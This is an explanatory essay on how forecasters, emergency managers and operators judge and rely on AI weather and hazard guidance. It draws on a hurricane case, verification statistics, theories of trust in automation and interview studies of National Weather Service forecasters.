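# How forecasters, emergency managers and infrastructure operators decide whether to rely on AI hazard forecasts

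## Who acts on hazard forecasts and what AI gives them

A hazard forecast predicts when and where a dangerous natural event, such as a hurricane, flood, hailstorm or wildfire, will strike. For decades weather services have built these forecasts mainly on physics-based models, which predict the weather by solving equations for the atmosphere. Since about 2022 they have also begun to use AI models, which learn from past weather data how the atmosphere tends to develop. Some AI models produce a ten-day forecast in minutes on a single chip, and the best match or beat physics-based models on common measures of accuracy.

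Forecasters use the word "guidance" for any model output or tool they consult before issuing a forecast or warning. AI guidance comes from a model that learned from data. Researchers have worked on AI estimates of tornadoes, hail, damaging wind and hurricane intensity for decades, according to Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues in *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*. AI2ES, a research institute for trustworthy AI in weather and climate funded by the US National Science Foundation, treats AI guidance as risk information for professional users such as weather forecasters, transportation officials, emergency managers and oil and gas companies. These users have to make different decisions about the same storm, and at different times.

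### The forecaster, the emergency manager and the operator

A forecaster decides what to predict and whether to warn. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for Atlantic hurricanes, predicts a storm's track and strength and issues watches and warnings for named stretches of coast. According to the NHC's *Tropical Storm Isaias Public Advisory* (2026), a hurricane watch typically comes 48 hours before the expected arrival of tropical-storm-force winds, which make outdoor preparation difficult or dangerous. The time between a forecast or warning and the hazard is called the lead time, and for a tornado it is often minutes.

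The NHC updates its hurricane forecasts every six hours, and its director, Michael Brennan, says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that human forecasters provide continuity when model output jumps between updates. When forecasters revise a forecast late, other people have already acted on the earlier version. If forecasters miss a hurricane, everyone who relies on them loses preparation time. A false alarm does little direct harm to the forecast office, but the people who boarded up or left bear the expense, and some of them may take the next warning less seriously.

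An emergency manager, usually a county or state official, uses the forecast to plan evacuation orders, shelters and road use. For a hurricane, the useful lead time is one to two days, because residents have to be off the roads before the wind rises. After a false alarm, the manager can rescind the order and close the shelters, but people have already lost wages and hospital patients have already faced the risk of being moved. A miss is much worse, because people are still in low-lying areas when the water comes and there is no safe way to get them out.

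Operators run ports, power grids, pipelines and oil platforms, and the lead time they need depends on how long a safe shutdown takes. An offshore company has to fly crews out while helicopters can still fly, whereas a port can keep working until much closer to the storm. Most shutdowns are reversible, though the operator loses output and restarting is slow. A utility that cuts power to keep its lines from starting a wildfire can also restore it, but the outage may do lasting harm to a customer who depends on electric medical equipment. A missed hazard can strand a crew, wreck equipment or let live power lines start a wildfire.

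### From model output to public action: Hurricane Isaias

*Data-driven recommendations for enhancing real-time natural hazard warnings, communication, and response* (Saunders, Forbes and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain that runs from observations through weather, hazard and impact forecasts to warnings and decisions. A good prediction can lose its value at any step. During the 2022 floods in Brisbane, Australia, the only hazard map that local government gave the public was a static image of the maximum flood extent, without depths or times. The flooding across the region killed 13 people and cut power to 180,000 customers for days.

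Hurricane Isaias, which hit the northern Gulf Coast of the United States in October 2026, is an example of the chain operating while models disagreed. The NHC issued its first advisory just before 4 pm US Central time on Tuesday 6 October, and by early Wednesday its official track led to the Mobile, Alabama, area, as the storm tracker Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026) recorded. Conventional models had initially favoured southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros reported that Google DeepMind's AI model had pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

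At 10 am on Wednesday, the NHC issued a hurricane watch for about 250 miles of coast from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida. Isaias was then a tropical storm with 45 mph winds, 540 miles from the mouth of the Mississippi. The official track still lay west of the DeepMind forecast, but EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that stronger and faster projections on the eastern side of the guidance led the NHC to issue its watches. If that account is right, AI guidance helped determine when the NHC issued the alert before the official track had fully shifted in response.

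Okaloosa County, Florida, which contains Destin, declared an emergency at 5 pm the same day. The Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias* (2026) reported mandatory evacuations for coastal Zones A and B, and shelters due to open at 6 pm on Thursday. County officials expected tropical-storm-force winds by midday on Friday, so their deadline was about eight hours before landfall. The NHC's forecasts allowed for a landfall anywhere between Mississippi and northwest Florida, which gave a county in that range enough reason to act without deciding which model was right.

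By 10 pm on Wednesday the National Hurricane Center was issuing warnings. Six hours later, in its *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026), the forecaster on duty wrote that physics-based models still put the track further west and AI models further east. For the official track, the forecaster relied on two aids that had performed best that year, the average of DeepMind's forecasts and a corrected blend of models known as HCCA. That track ran north near the Alabama–Florida border, about 60 miles west of where Isaias came ashore some 40 hours later, but the hurricane warning extended far enough east to include Destin.

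Offshore companies had begun shutting down production by then. WCOA's *First Atlantic Hurricane of 2026 Season Triggers Gulf Coast Energy Shut-Downs* (2026) reported that about 25% of Gulf oil output and 16% of gas output had been suspended before dawn on Thursday. By early afternoon, nearly two-thirds of oil production had stopped, according to Schuler's *Hurricane Isaias Shuts Down Nearly Two-Thirds of Gulf Oil Production* (2026). Neither Okaloosa County nor the operators could wait for the models to agree. At 4 am on Thursday, when the models still disagreed, the county was eleven hours into its emergency and operators had already shut down about a quarter of the Gulf's oil output.

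Mobile was at the other edge of the forecast. Yonge (2026), in *Mobile Bay is shutting down in preparation of Hurricane Isaias*, reported that people there were preparing and leaving on Thursday. Alabama's governor ordered visitors out of Gulf Shores, Orange Beach and Dauphin Island that day, according to ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026). The Coast Guard's Mobile sector had closed its ports by late Friday morning, according to The Waterways Journal's *Isaias Nears Major Hurricane Strength As Sector Mobile Ports Close* (2026). At 4 pm, with the storm 90 miles south of Pensacola and no time left for long evacuations, the National Hurricane Center used the headline of its *Hurricane Isaias Public Advisory* (2026) to tell residents to seek safe shelter.

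Isaias made landfall near Destin at about 8:30 pm on Friday with 105 mph winds. CBS News' *Deadly Isaias weakens, rain and flooding remain a threat as storm moves* (2026) reported that the storm killed people and left nearly 900,000 without power. Mobile is roughly 90 miles west of Destin, so someone tallying forecasts afterwards might well count the closure of its port as a false alarm. That would not make the closure a bad decision given the information available on Thursday.

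### What AI guidance takes in and gives out

Some AI tools convert the output of a physics-based model into the probability of a hazard. AI2ES showed forecasters two such prototypes, one for severe hail and one for storm mode (how a storm is organised, for example as a single rotating cell or a long line). The hail tool is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts a case using yes-or-no tests of the predicted conditions, such as whether the wind changes sharply with height, and the trees' combined results give a probability. The storm-mode tool is a convolutional neural network, which detects spatial patterns in gridded data. Tools like these can correct a physics-based model's habitual errors, but they are much less able to correct a one-off error, such as placing today's storm in the wrong county.

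Global AI models predict the weather itself. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one called AIFS Single, described in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025). It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. ECMWF then feeds that prediction back in to predict the next six hours. Forty such steps produce a ten-day forecast and take about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. The output includes temperature, wind, rain and snow, as well as quantities that operators want, such as river runoff, sunlight at the ground and wind at 100 metres, near the height of turbine hubs.

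The developers trained AIFS first on reconstructed global weather from 1979 to 2022 and then on ECMWF's own recent analyses, penalising the square of its errors. This favours smoother forecasts, because a sharp rain band in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the rain fell and once where it was forecast but did not fall. A learned model also lacks equations that rule out impossible results. An earlier version of AIFS predicted negative rainfall until the developers added a final layer that prevents it.

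Germany's weather service, the DWD, made a different trade-off in its own global model. The model forecasts in three-hour steps on a 13-kilometre grid, compared with roughly 28 kilometres for AIFS (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *AICON*). The team tried training it on a chain of eight steps but found that this wiped out small-scale detail, so it went back to training on single steps.

A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so forecasters use an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread indicates the uncertainty. DeepMind's hurricane model could generate 50 scenarios of a storm's track, size and intensity up to 15 days ahead when it appeared in 2025, according to WJXT's *National Hurricane Center teams up with Google AI to improve hurricane forecasts* (2025). If 15 of the 50 bring hurricane-force winds to a port, the raw probability is 30%. The average of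 the 50 tracks, which the NHC relied on for Isaias, is a single track and doesn't show that probability. AI models run so fast that ensembles can be made larger. Wallace Hogsett, the NHC's science operations officer, expects thousands of possible outcomes per storm before long, in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

Hogsett also values AI models as independent guidance because they make different kinds of errors from physics-based models. But the two are only partly independent. ECMWF starts AIFS from analyses that its physics-based system produces, so an error in those analyses would affect both. Agreement between an AI model and a physics-based one is therefore weaker evidence for a forecast than it would be if the models were fully independent.

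All three centres now use AI guidance officially, though in different ways. ECMWF has run AIFS Single as a fully operational part of its routine forecast service since 25 February 2025, and the DWD has done the same with AICON since 2 March 2026. At the NHC, forecasters consult AI models but still write the forecast themselves. The centre tested DeepMind's model during the 2025 season, began consulting it for official forecasts that year, and by October 2026 was naming it among its best guidance for storm tracks.

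Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of about a day. For a county like Okaloosa, an extra day can mean ordering an evacuation on Wednesday instead of Thursday. The gain is specific to that model, and Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, stresses how much AI models differ. AI models also change quickly. ECMWF replaced its first operational AIFS after six months to fix a problem with rainfall, and Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, showed that DeepMind was already running an experimental 64-member successor in September.

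### How forecasters keep score

Verification is the systematic comparison of past forecasts with what happened. Suppose a forecaster decides every day for 1,000 days whether to warn one county of severe hail, with these invented results:

| | Hail | No hail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No warning | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of hail days that had a warning, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by hail, here 20 of 50, or 40%. Improving one tends to worsen the other. A more cautious forecaster might warn on 80 days and catch 36 of the 40 hail days, which raises the hit rate to 90% but also raises the false alarm ratio to 55%.

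Many AI tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. A calibrated probability matches how often the event happens, so hail should fall on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Calibration is of little use by itself. A tool that gave 4% every day would be perfectly calibrated over these 1,000 days but would not help anyone decide when to act.

Raw accuracy misleads too, because hail is rare. The forecaster in the table was right on 97% of days, but someone who never warned would have been right on 96%. Skill measures improvement over such a baseline:

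skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

Here the forecaster made 30 errors and the baseline made 40, so skill is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. For hurricane tracks, the usual "no-skill" baseline combines climatology (how past storms behaved) with persistence (the assumption that the storm keeps moving as it is). The same model has lower skill against a more accurate baseline. EconoTimes cites an average five-day track error of 230 kilometres for DeepMind's system in 2023 and 2024, against 370 for ECMWF's conventional ensemble. That is 38% skill relative to an already good forecast.

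Claims about skill also need to specify a variable and a lead time. Hogsett maintains that the NHC's official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast at nearly every lead time in 2025, and the NHC's own verification found the model slightly more accurate at lead times of 12 to 72 hours. The 2025 track results therefore go against Hogsett's claim. For intensity, however, Brennan said the NHC's blended forecast did better than DeepMind's model during Isaias.

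## What it means to trust a forecast tool

Skill scores describe how a tool has performed over many past forecasts. The person on shift has to decide whether to rely on a single forecast, often before anyone can know whether it is right. People usually call this a question of trust, but the word has several meanings, and a person can trust a tool in one sense but not in another on the same evening.

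Suppose a forecaster has used an AI hail tool for two springs and found it good. She trusts it, meaning that she is willing to issue warnings based on its output, knowing that some will be wrong. In February, a line of storms approaches a town one evening and the tool gives a 40% chance of severe hail. She has low confidence in this prediction because she has rarely seen the tool run on winter storms. But the local radar is down, the storms are 15 minutes away and she has no other guidance on hail, so she issues the warning. She has relied on the tool, because its output changed what she did. She has no way of knowing that when the tool gives 40% on winter days, hail follows only 10% of the time. Its trustworthiness in this situation is therefore poor, regardless of her opinion of it.

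Bostrom and colleagues describe a forecaster who trusts a type of AI guidance in one weather situation but has little confidence in it in another. Forecasters may also follow a tool they distrust because office rules require it, or be too busy to open one they trust. An observer therefore can't infer trust from behaviour alone, or reliably predict behaviour from a survey of trust.

### Trust as accepted vulnerability

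The most widely used definition of trust was written for managers and employees. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. In this model, trust depends on how readily the person trusts people in general and on how they see the other party's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards them) and integrity (keeping to principles they accept).

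Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, the willingness to rely on another party, from acting on that trust, because only the action exposes anyone to harm. They propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation and act if the trust is greater. This comparison can't be calculated, because trust and risk have no common unit, but it explains why a forecaster might follow a tool for a routine rain forecast and hesitate to follow it when an evacuation depends on it.

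In the same article, Mayer and colleagues argue that a farmer who plants a crop is taking a risk on rain but isn't trusting anyone, because meteorologists only provide data about the weather and don't control it. This is not very convincing. Doctors don't control diseases either, yet a patient who acts on a diagnosis depends on the doctor's skill and care, and a farmer who plants on a forecast depends on the meteorologist's in the same way. Mayer and colleagues also restrict trust to parties that the person sees as acting with a will of their own, which is a stronger reason not to apply their definition to a hail tool, since the tool has no will.

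Nine years later, the engineering researchers Lee and See dropped that condition. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine produce this attitude, the attitude feeds an intention to use the machine, and the intention may lead to reliance. An operator who intends to use the machine may still not rely on it for reasons unrelated to trust, such as having no time to switch it on or finding that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore object to defining trust as an intention or a behaviour, because researchers would then confuse the effects of trust with those of workload or self-confidence.

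They also sort the information people base trust on into performance, process and purpose. For the hail tool, performance is its record, including in this kind of weather. Process is how it works and whether that suits the current storm, and purpose is what its developers built it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A forecaster who knows only that a tool has a good record can't interpret its first bad miss, but one who knows that the developers trained it on spring storms can keep using it in spring. Bostrom and colleagues note that trust in AI drops sharply after errors and recovers slowly.

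### Trust in people, confidence in performance

The risk researchers Earle and Siegrist instead distinguish trust from confidence. In their *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* (2008), known as TCC, both are reasons to cooperate with someone, for example by acting on their advice. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to others because they seem to share one's intentions or values. Confidence is a belief, from experience or evidence, that events will turn out as expected. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003), an earlier study of the risks of electromagnetic fields, also distinguished shared values from performance.

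In forecasting, confidence comes from verification, while trust concerns the people behind the tool. An emergency manager might ask whether the developers weigh a missed flood against a false alarm as she would. Developers build such judgements into the software. For instance, ECMWF's choice to penalise squared errors may not suit a user who cares mostly about the most intense rain.

According to the TCC model, people who know little about a subject rely on trust because they have no record to go by. The evidence for this is weak. An influential study from 2000 found that trust in the authorities was linked to lower perceived risk only among people who felt they knew little, but its sample was 90 students. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 risks, and found that the link was slightly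 stronger among people who felt well informed (a standardised effect of −0.18, against −0.15 among the less informed). In an exploratory analysis, trust mattered a little more to people who felt they had too little personal control over a risk.

The participants were laypeople rating authorities, so the results may not carry over to professionals rating software. But forecasters resemble the low-control group in that they can't change the weather and usually can't change the model. Bostrom and colleagues add that trust and confidence correlate so highly in surveys that researchers question whether they can be separated. The distinction is still useful to someone choosing a tool, because a good verification record can't show what the tool's developers were aiming for.

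### Uncertainty, stakes and time to check

On all these accounts, trust matters only when the user has something to lose. A simple formula, which treats its three factors as separate, shows where the exposure comes from:

expected harm = chance the guidance is wrong × loss from acting on it × chance the error goes unnoticed until too late

Suppose an emergency manager has an AI forecast that a river will stay below the top of a levee. There is a 10% chance that the forecast is badly wrong, a flood without an evacuation would cost $20 million, and she has no time to check. Her expected harm from relying on the forecast is $2 million.

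Trust requires uncertainty about the guidance itself, because a user who knew the forecast was right would risk nothing by following it. If a user knows that a 30% flood probability is well calibrated, the river may still flood, but the user is taking a gamble at known odds, much as Mayer's farmer does. Trust is needed when the user can't tell whether floods follow such forecasts about 30% of the time.

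The harm from an error also depends on what is at stake. If residents have already moved themselves and their cars to high ground for another reason, the possible loss might fall to $2 million and the expected harm to $200,000. If there were nothing of value behind the levee, a wrong forecast would do no harm, and she could use the forecast without trusting it.

Whether a user catches a forecast error before acting depends on how much time there is to check. If an upstream river gauge exposed three-quarters of bad forecasts early enough to evacuate, the expected harm would fall from $2 million to $500,000. Lee and See make the same point about organisations, where trust replaces supervision once direct observation becomes impractical. Forecasters often stop checking because they run out of time. New observations and model output reach them every few minutes to hours, as Bostrom and colleagues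 describe, and federal policy sets deadlines for many of their products.

The need for trust is the product of these factors, so reducing any one of them reduces it, and bringing one to zero removes it. Okaloosa County's evacuation order during Isaias made sense under either model's track, so the county needed little trust in either model.

The factors are not independent. Unusual weather can make a learned model more likely to be wrong and its errors harder for a forecaster to recognise. A check is also less useful if it may share the model's error, as when a forecaster compares AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based model.

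The formula also leaves out who suffers the harm. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between the risk taken by people who make a decision and the danger faced by people who live with its results. A forecaster who relies on a bad flood forecast may damage her reputation and feel guilty, but residents who were never asked whether they trusted the model may drown.

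People don't necessarily trust a tool more when they need to. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* reviews the limited research on risk and trust in automation and concludes that people behave differently towards a machine when risk is present. Experiments in which nothing is at stake may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave at a warning desk.

### Should trust match measured performance?

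Lee and See argue that trust should match what a machine can do, and they call this match calibration. (A calibrated probability is different because it is a property of the forecasts, not of anyone's trust in them.) Too much trust leads to over-reliance. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills under-relied on automatic controllers, rejecting them because they trusted them too little.

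Lee and See argue that trust should be correct on average, respond to real differences in capability, and attach to particular functions and situations. A forecaster who trusted the hail tool equally in April and February might have the right average level of trust over the year but the wrong level in both months.

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, describe trustworthiness in practice as perceptual, meaning that users judge for themselves whether, when and how far to trust a model's output, even if its developers have met every standard. They also call it context-dependent, because the judgement can change with time pressure or high stakes. McGovern, in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, reports that participants in a 2024 testbed preferred a physics-based model to AI models more often than it outperformed them on objective scores.

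Bostrom and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Wirz paper, give reasons to doubt that standards can settle the question of trust. Trust is partly a feeling, which can spread from one part of a system to another, or from one day to the next, without any change in performance. Colleagues and employers also influence it. Bostrom and colleagues compare AI standards with limits on exposure to drugs or chemicals, where an amount that is safe for an adult can harm a child. Similarly, a model accurate enough for a minor decision may cause unacceptable harm in a major one.

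We can still judge whether someone was right to rely on a tool. Wirz and colleagues explain how users come to see a tool as trustworthy, and that perception can be checked against the tool's record, for example by counting whether hail followed its 40% forecasts four times in ten. Trustworthiness is more than a matter of perception, because users can be wrong about it, as the crew of the Royal Majesty were when they trusted their navigation system too much.

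The argument from context does refute a simple performance standard. A 75% hit rate with a 40% false alarm ratio, as in the invented hail table, could easily justify moving cars under cover but not moving hospital patients. Whether a user was justified in relying on the guidance depends on how accurate it was in that kind of situation, what the user could have known at the time, what else they could have consulted and what the consequences of each kind of error would have been. It does not depend on the user's feelings, so an anxious forecaster and a calm one who take the same action on the same evidence are equally justified.

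Trust is harder to match to performance than reliance is, because a questionnaire rating of five out of seven can't be equated with a forecast skill of 25%. To assess reliance, an observer can count how often a user followed the guidance when it was right and when it was wrong, though rare hazards may not provide enough past cases. Bostrom and colleagues leave the dispute open but suggest that a gap between a user's perception and a standard may reveal a fixable problem, such as a standard that omits a factor users have good reason to care about.

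### Is "trust" the wrong word?

Bostrom and colleagues quote Siegrist, one of the two researchers behind the TCC model, as concluding that trust "is not an appropriate term to describe the reliance on modern technology". He reaches this conclusion because, in his model, trust depends on shared values and a machine's record can only support confidence. Paaßen and colleagues describe some philosophers who reach the same view because they reserve genuine trust for relationships in which betrayal is possible, and it makes little sense to feel betrayed by a car.

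Siegrist is right that a hail tool can't have goodwill towards its users. But the people who develop such tools choose the training data, which errors to penalise and whether to disclose the weaknesses they know about. A developer who hid a tool's poor winter record would have betrayed the forecaster in the ordinary sense. Much of what people call trust in a tool could therefore be described as confidence in its output plus trust in the people who make and maintain it.

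Replacing "trust" with "confidence" would leave no word for the forecaster's willingness in February to act on a prediction in which she had little confidence. "Confidence" is also ambiguous. It can mean confidence earned through evidence, but Mayer and colleagues adopt Luhmann's nearly opposite usage, in which people are confident when they don't consider alternatives at all, like someone who leaves home each morning without a weapon. In that sense, a forecaster who follows the tool out of habit is confident, and she begins to trust it only when she recognises that it could fail and chooses it anyway.

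Replacing the word "trust" would not change the test of whether reliance was justified, but it might make people less inclined to treat software as a colleague, which is a reasonable aim. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, warns that most research on trust and risk uses surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect. A survey showing that forecasters trust a tool they use often can't establish whether the trust led to the use or the reverse.

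### The case for healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust of AI can be appropriate and even desirable, whereas most of this literature treats it as a fault to correct. They define "healthy distrust" as a justified, careful stance towards a particular use of AI. Their example is a health-risk score that an insurer uses to set premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the score, customers still have reason to distrust it because the insurer gains from overestimating their risk.

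They also argue that trust and distrust can coexist, rather than being opposite ends of one scale. A user can trust a system on the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it on others. Lee and See report an experiment that fits this view. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. People who readily trust a machine can evidently still watch it for failures.

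Distrust has to rest on something the user does trust. Paaßen and colleagues describe a doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis because it conflicts with experience. A forecaster who overrules an AI rain forecast may likewise be trusting the radar, or her knowledge of how a valley floods. If the radar is faulty or her memory selective, her distrust is no better founded than blind trust would have been. Healthy distrust can therefore be tested in the same way as reliance, by asking how good the trusted source was.

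Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that people without the relevant expertise may have no sound basis for distrust, that workplace rules may force people to follow a system they doubt, and that distrust could delay useful systems. They answer that many current uses of AI should be delayed, given the record of discrimination and surveillance. That answer suits a decision about whether to adopt a hail tool, which an office can spend months making, but it doesn't suit a tornado warning, where hesitation uses up the lead time and the forecaster and the public mostly want the same thing.

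Psychological research suggests that people in a distrustful frame of mind do better in unusual situations where routine strategies fail, but are also more likely to disbelieve correct information. Extreme weather is such a situation, although much of this research concerns deception between people and may not apply to software. The sensible time for forecasters on a warning desk to be distrustful is before the shift, when they can find out which storms the developers trained the tool on and agree when to discount its output. The forecaster in February would then have known that the 40% was probably too high. She would still have had no radar and only 15 minutes to decide, and if the precaution was cheap enough, even a 10% chance of hail might have justified the warning.

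## How forecasters judge a new AI tool before they rely on it

To decide before a shift how far to follow a new AI tool, a forecaster can read how it works, look up its record and study sample output. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, observed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters doing this in online interviews between October 2021 and May 2022. The interviews typically lasted an hour and a half. Each forecaster worked at a different local office, and their experience ranged from 1 to 29 years. Nine examined the AI2ES storm-mode tool and seven examined the hail tool. Both tools are prototypes that predict up to 36 hours ahead, and none of the forecasters had seen them before.

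### Two ratings and six pieces of information

Each forecaster first read a slide of basic background and rated how trustworthy they thought the tool was, from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). They then opened six virtual sticky notes, each with details about one aspect of the tool, and sorted the notes by whether each one raised, lowered or did not change their assessment. While reading, they said whatever came to mind. This method, known as thinking aloud, captures people's reasoning as it happens, so they don't have to reconstruct it later. At the end, they rated the tool again.

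The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the seven forecasters who saw the hail tool declined to give a first rating because they felt they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. The table shows how many forecasters sorted each note into each pile. For the note on training, Cains and colleagues report the choices of only 14 of the 16 forecasters.

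| Information about the tool | Lowered | No effect | Raised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI technique | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Training | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Verification | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Developers | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Interactive output (storm mode only) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm mode only) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail only) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

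Verification statistics raised forecasters' assessments most often, but some forecasters found the statistics hard to interpret. One correctly read the hail tool's scores as showing that it did well on low-probability events. Because guidance usually does badly on those events, the forecaster suspected they had misread the scores and asked for more information.

Forecasters also reacted differently to the fact that people had hand-sorted the storm images used to train the storm-mode tool. Several found this human involvement reassuring, while one pointed out that people disagree about how to classify such storms.

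Forecasters disagreed most about the tool's use with a second weather model. The developers had trained the storm-mode tool on the output of one physics-based model and then applied it to another, called HRRR. Two forecasters trusted the tool less because of this, with good reason, since a learned model can fail on inputs that differ from its training data. Four trusted it more, partly because it placed storm types where they expected them from the HRRR output. This is some evidence that the tool also works on HRRR output, but a few plausible maps aren't enough to estimate how often it would fail.

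Only 3 of the 94 verdicts in the table were negative, so it is hard to know how discerning the forecasters were. The verification results they saw were good enough to impress several of them, and no comparison group examined a poor tool. The rise in ratings shows that favourable information reassures forecasters. To test whether they can tell a good tool from a bad one, researchers would have to show some of them a tool with, say, a poor winter record and see whether the ratings fell. Cains and colleagues warn developers not to treat the counts as a checklist.

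### Does the output fit the forecaster's mental picture?

Experienced forecasters have a mental picture of how storms form and develop, which meteorologists call a conceptual model. Many of the 16 forecasters began by comparing the tool's output with that picture. One rated the storm-mode tool an 8 at first sight because the storms evolved as expected, but added that a mismatch wouldn't have proved the tool wrong. Another noticed a high probability of a supercell (a storm with a rotating updraft) behind a line of storms, where supercells seemed unlikely, and wanted to look at the inputs to find out why.

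Checking whether a tool's output looks right to a forecaster takes seconds and catches garbled or physically absurd results. It is much weaker as a test of accuracy, because a tool can improve her forecasts only when it disagrees with her. Suppose a forecaster makes a yes-or-no hail forecast on 100 stormy days and gets 80 right. A tool disagrees with her on 20 of those days and is right on 15 of them. If she followed the tool on those 20 days, she would get 90 right overall. If she trusted only output that fit her expectations, she would reject the tool on all 20 days and still get 80 right.

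The forecasters also asked what a new tool was for. Several welcomed the storm-mode tool at once because storm mode is hard to predict and they had nothing else like it. The hail tool resembled a product they already received from the Storm Prediction Center, which issues national outlooks for severe storms. Forecasters have more guidance than they can look at during a busy shift, so they may never open a tool that duplicates an existing one.

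### Why an 8 was not enough

One forecaster raised their rating of the hail tool from 2 to 8 after examining it, but still would not trust it completely. (Cains and colleagues give the first rating as 2, but their appendix quotes the same forecaster among those who started between 4 and 6.) The forecaster had effectively seen two cases, knew that machine learning can produce spurious results, and wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. Earlier in the interview, the forecaster had said that a report of a model working well elsewhere did not convince them until they had tried the model several times themselves.

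That caution was reasonable, because a tool that is right only 60% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting two cases in a row right. The sticky notes also covered mostly how a tool works, which Lee and See call process. They included overall verification scores, but a forecaster needs to know how the tool performs on local storms, and can often learn that only by watching it.

Cains and colleagues describe three phases in which forecasters evaluate new guidance. First, forecasters encounter the tool and the information its developers supply. Then they investigate it outside their forecasting shifts, studying past cases and learning when and why it fails. Finally, they watch it run in real time and may begin to use it. The phases can overlap or occur in a different order. The researchers observed the first encounter directly during the interviews, but their description of the later phases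 relies on what forecasters said they do.

In a survey before the interviews, at least half of the forecasters considered it essential, both in training and on shift, to know how well a tool's forecasts verify and how it fails, and to be able to compare it with observations. Their other needs differed between the two settings. For training, most also wanted to examine the tool's predictions for past cases. On shift, they wanted to compare it with similar guidance and see whether its forecast had changed from one run to the next. One forecaster wanted to be told how the probabilities were derived before the storm season began, not on the day of a storm.

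With repeated use, forecasters build up what one of them called a "catalog or library" of which model does best in which weather. They can then correct for a model's usual errors. A slightly less accurate tool with familiar faults may therefore be more useful, for a while, than a better one whose faults nobody in the office has learned.

Personal experience is a small sample, though. In the invented hail table, hail fell on 40 of 1,000 days. A forecaster who worked one day in four would see about ten of them, and a tool with a true hit rate of 75% could easily have predicted anywhere from five to all ten. Two colleagues could therefore reach opposite opinions of the tool. Experience can reveal local faults that don't show up in national statistics, but it is a poor way to estimate how often a tool is right.

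### What the "AI" label changes

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, asked what forecasters thought of AI in general. They combined the 16 interviews about severe storms with 13 about a prototype tool for coastal fog, which they held between December 2022 and July 2023. The two papers share the 16 storm interviews, more than half of the total here, so they don't independently support each other where they agree.

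To test whether the AI label affected forecasters' views, the researchers randomly chose 12 of the 29 to hear only about "new guidance" until the end of the interview. When these forecasters learned that the tool used AI, none of them said it lowered their opinion. Several didn't care as long as the tool performed well. One thought it made knowing the training data especially important. Others became more enthusiastic, including one who associated machine learning with the state of the art but admitted that this was probably the wrong way to think about it. In the think-aloud task, Cains and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between forecasters who knew the tool used AI and those who didn't.

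This is good evidence that the AI label doesn't make forecasters reject a tool outright. The evidence can't rule out a smaller effect, because the groups were small and several forecasters had already recognised the tool as AI from the term "convolutional neural network". They cared more about what the field was called. Most preferred "machine learning", and only one of the 29 preferred "artificial intelligence", which some associated with films in which AI goes wrong.

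### Hopes, and fears about extremes and jobs

Forecasters hoped that AI would find patterns in more data than a person can process, run faster than existing models and correct those models' recurring errors. Some looked forward to spending less time studying guidance and more time advising users such as the Coast Guard.

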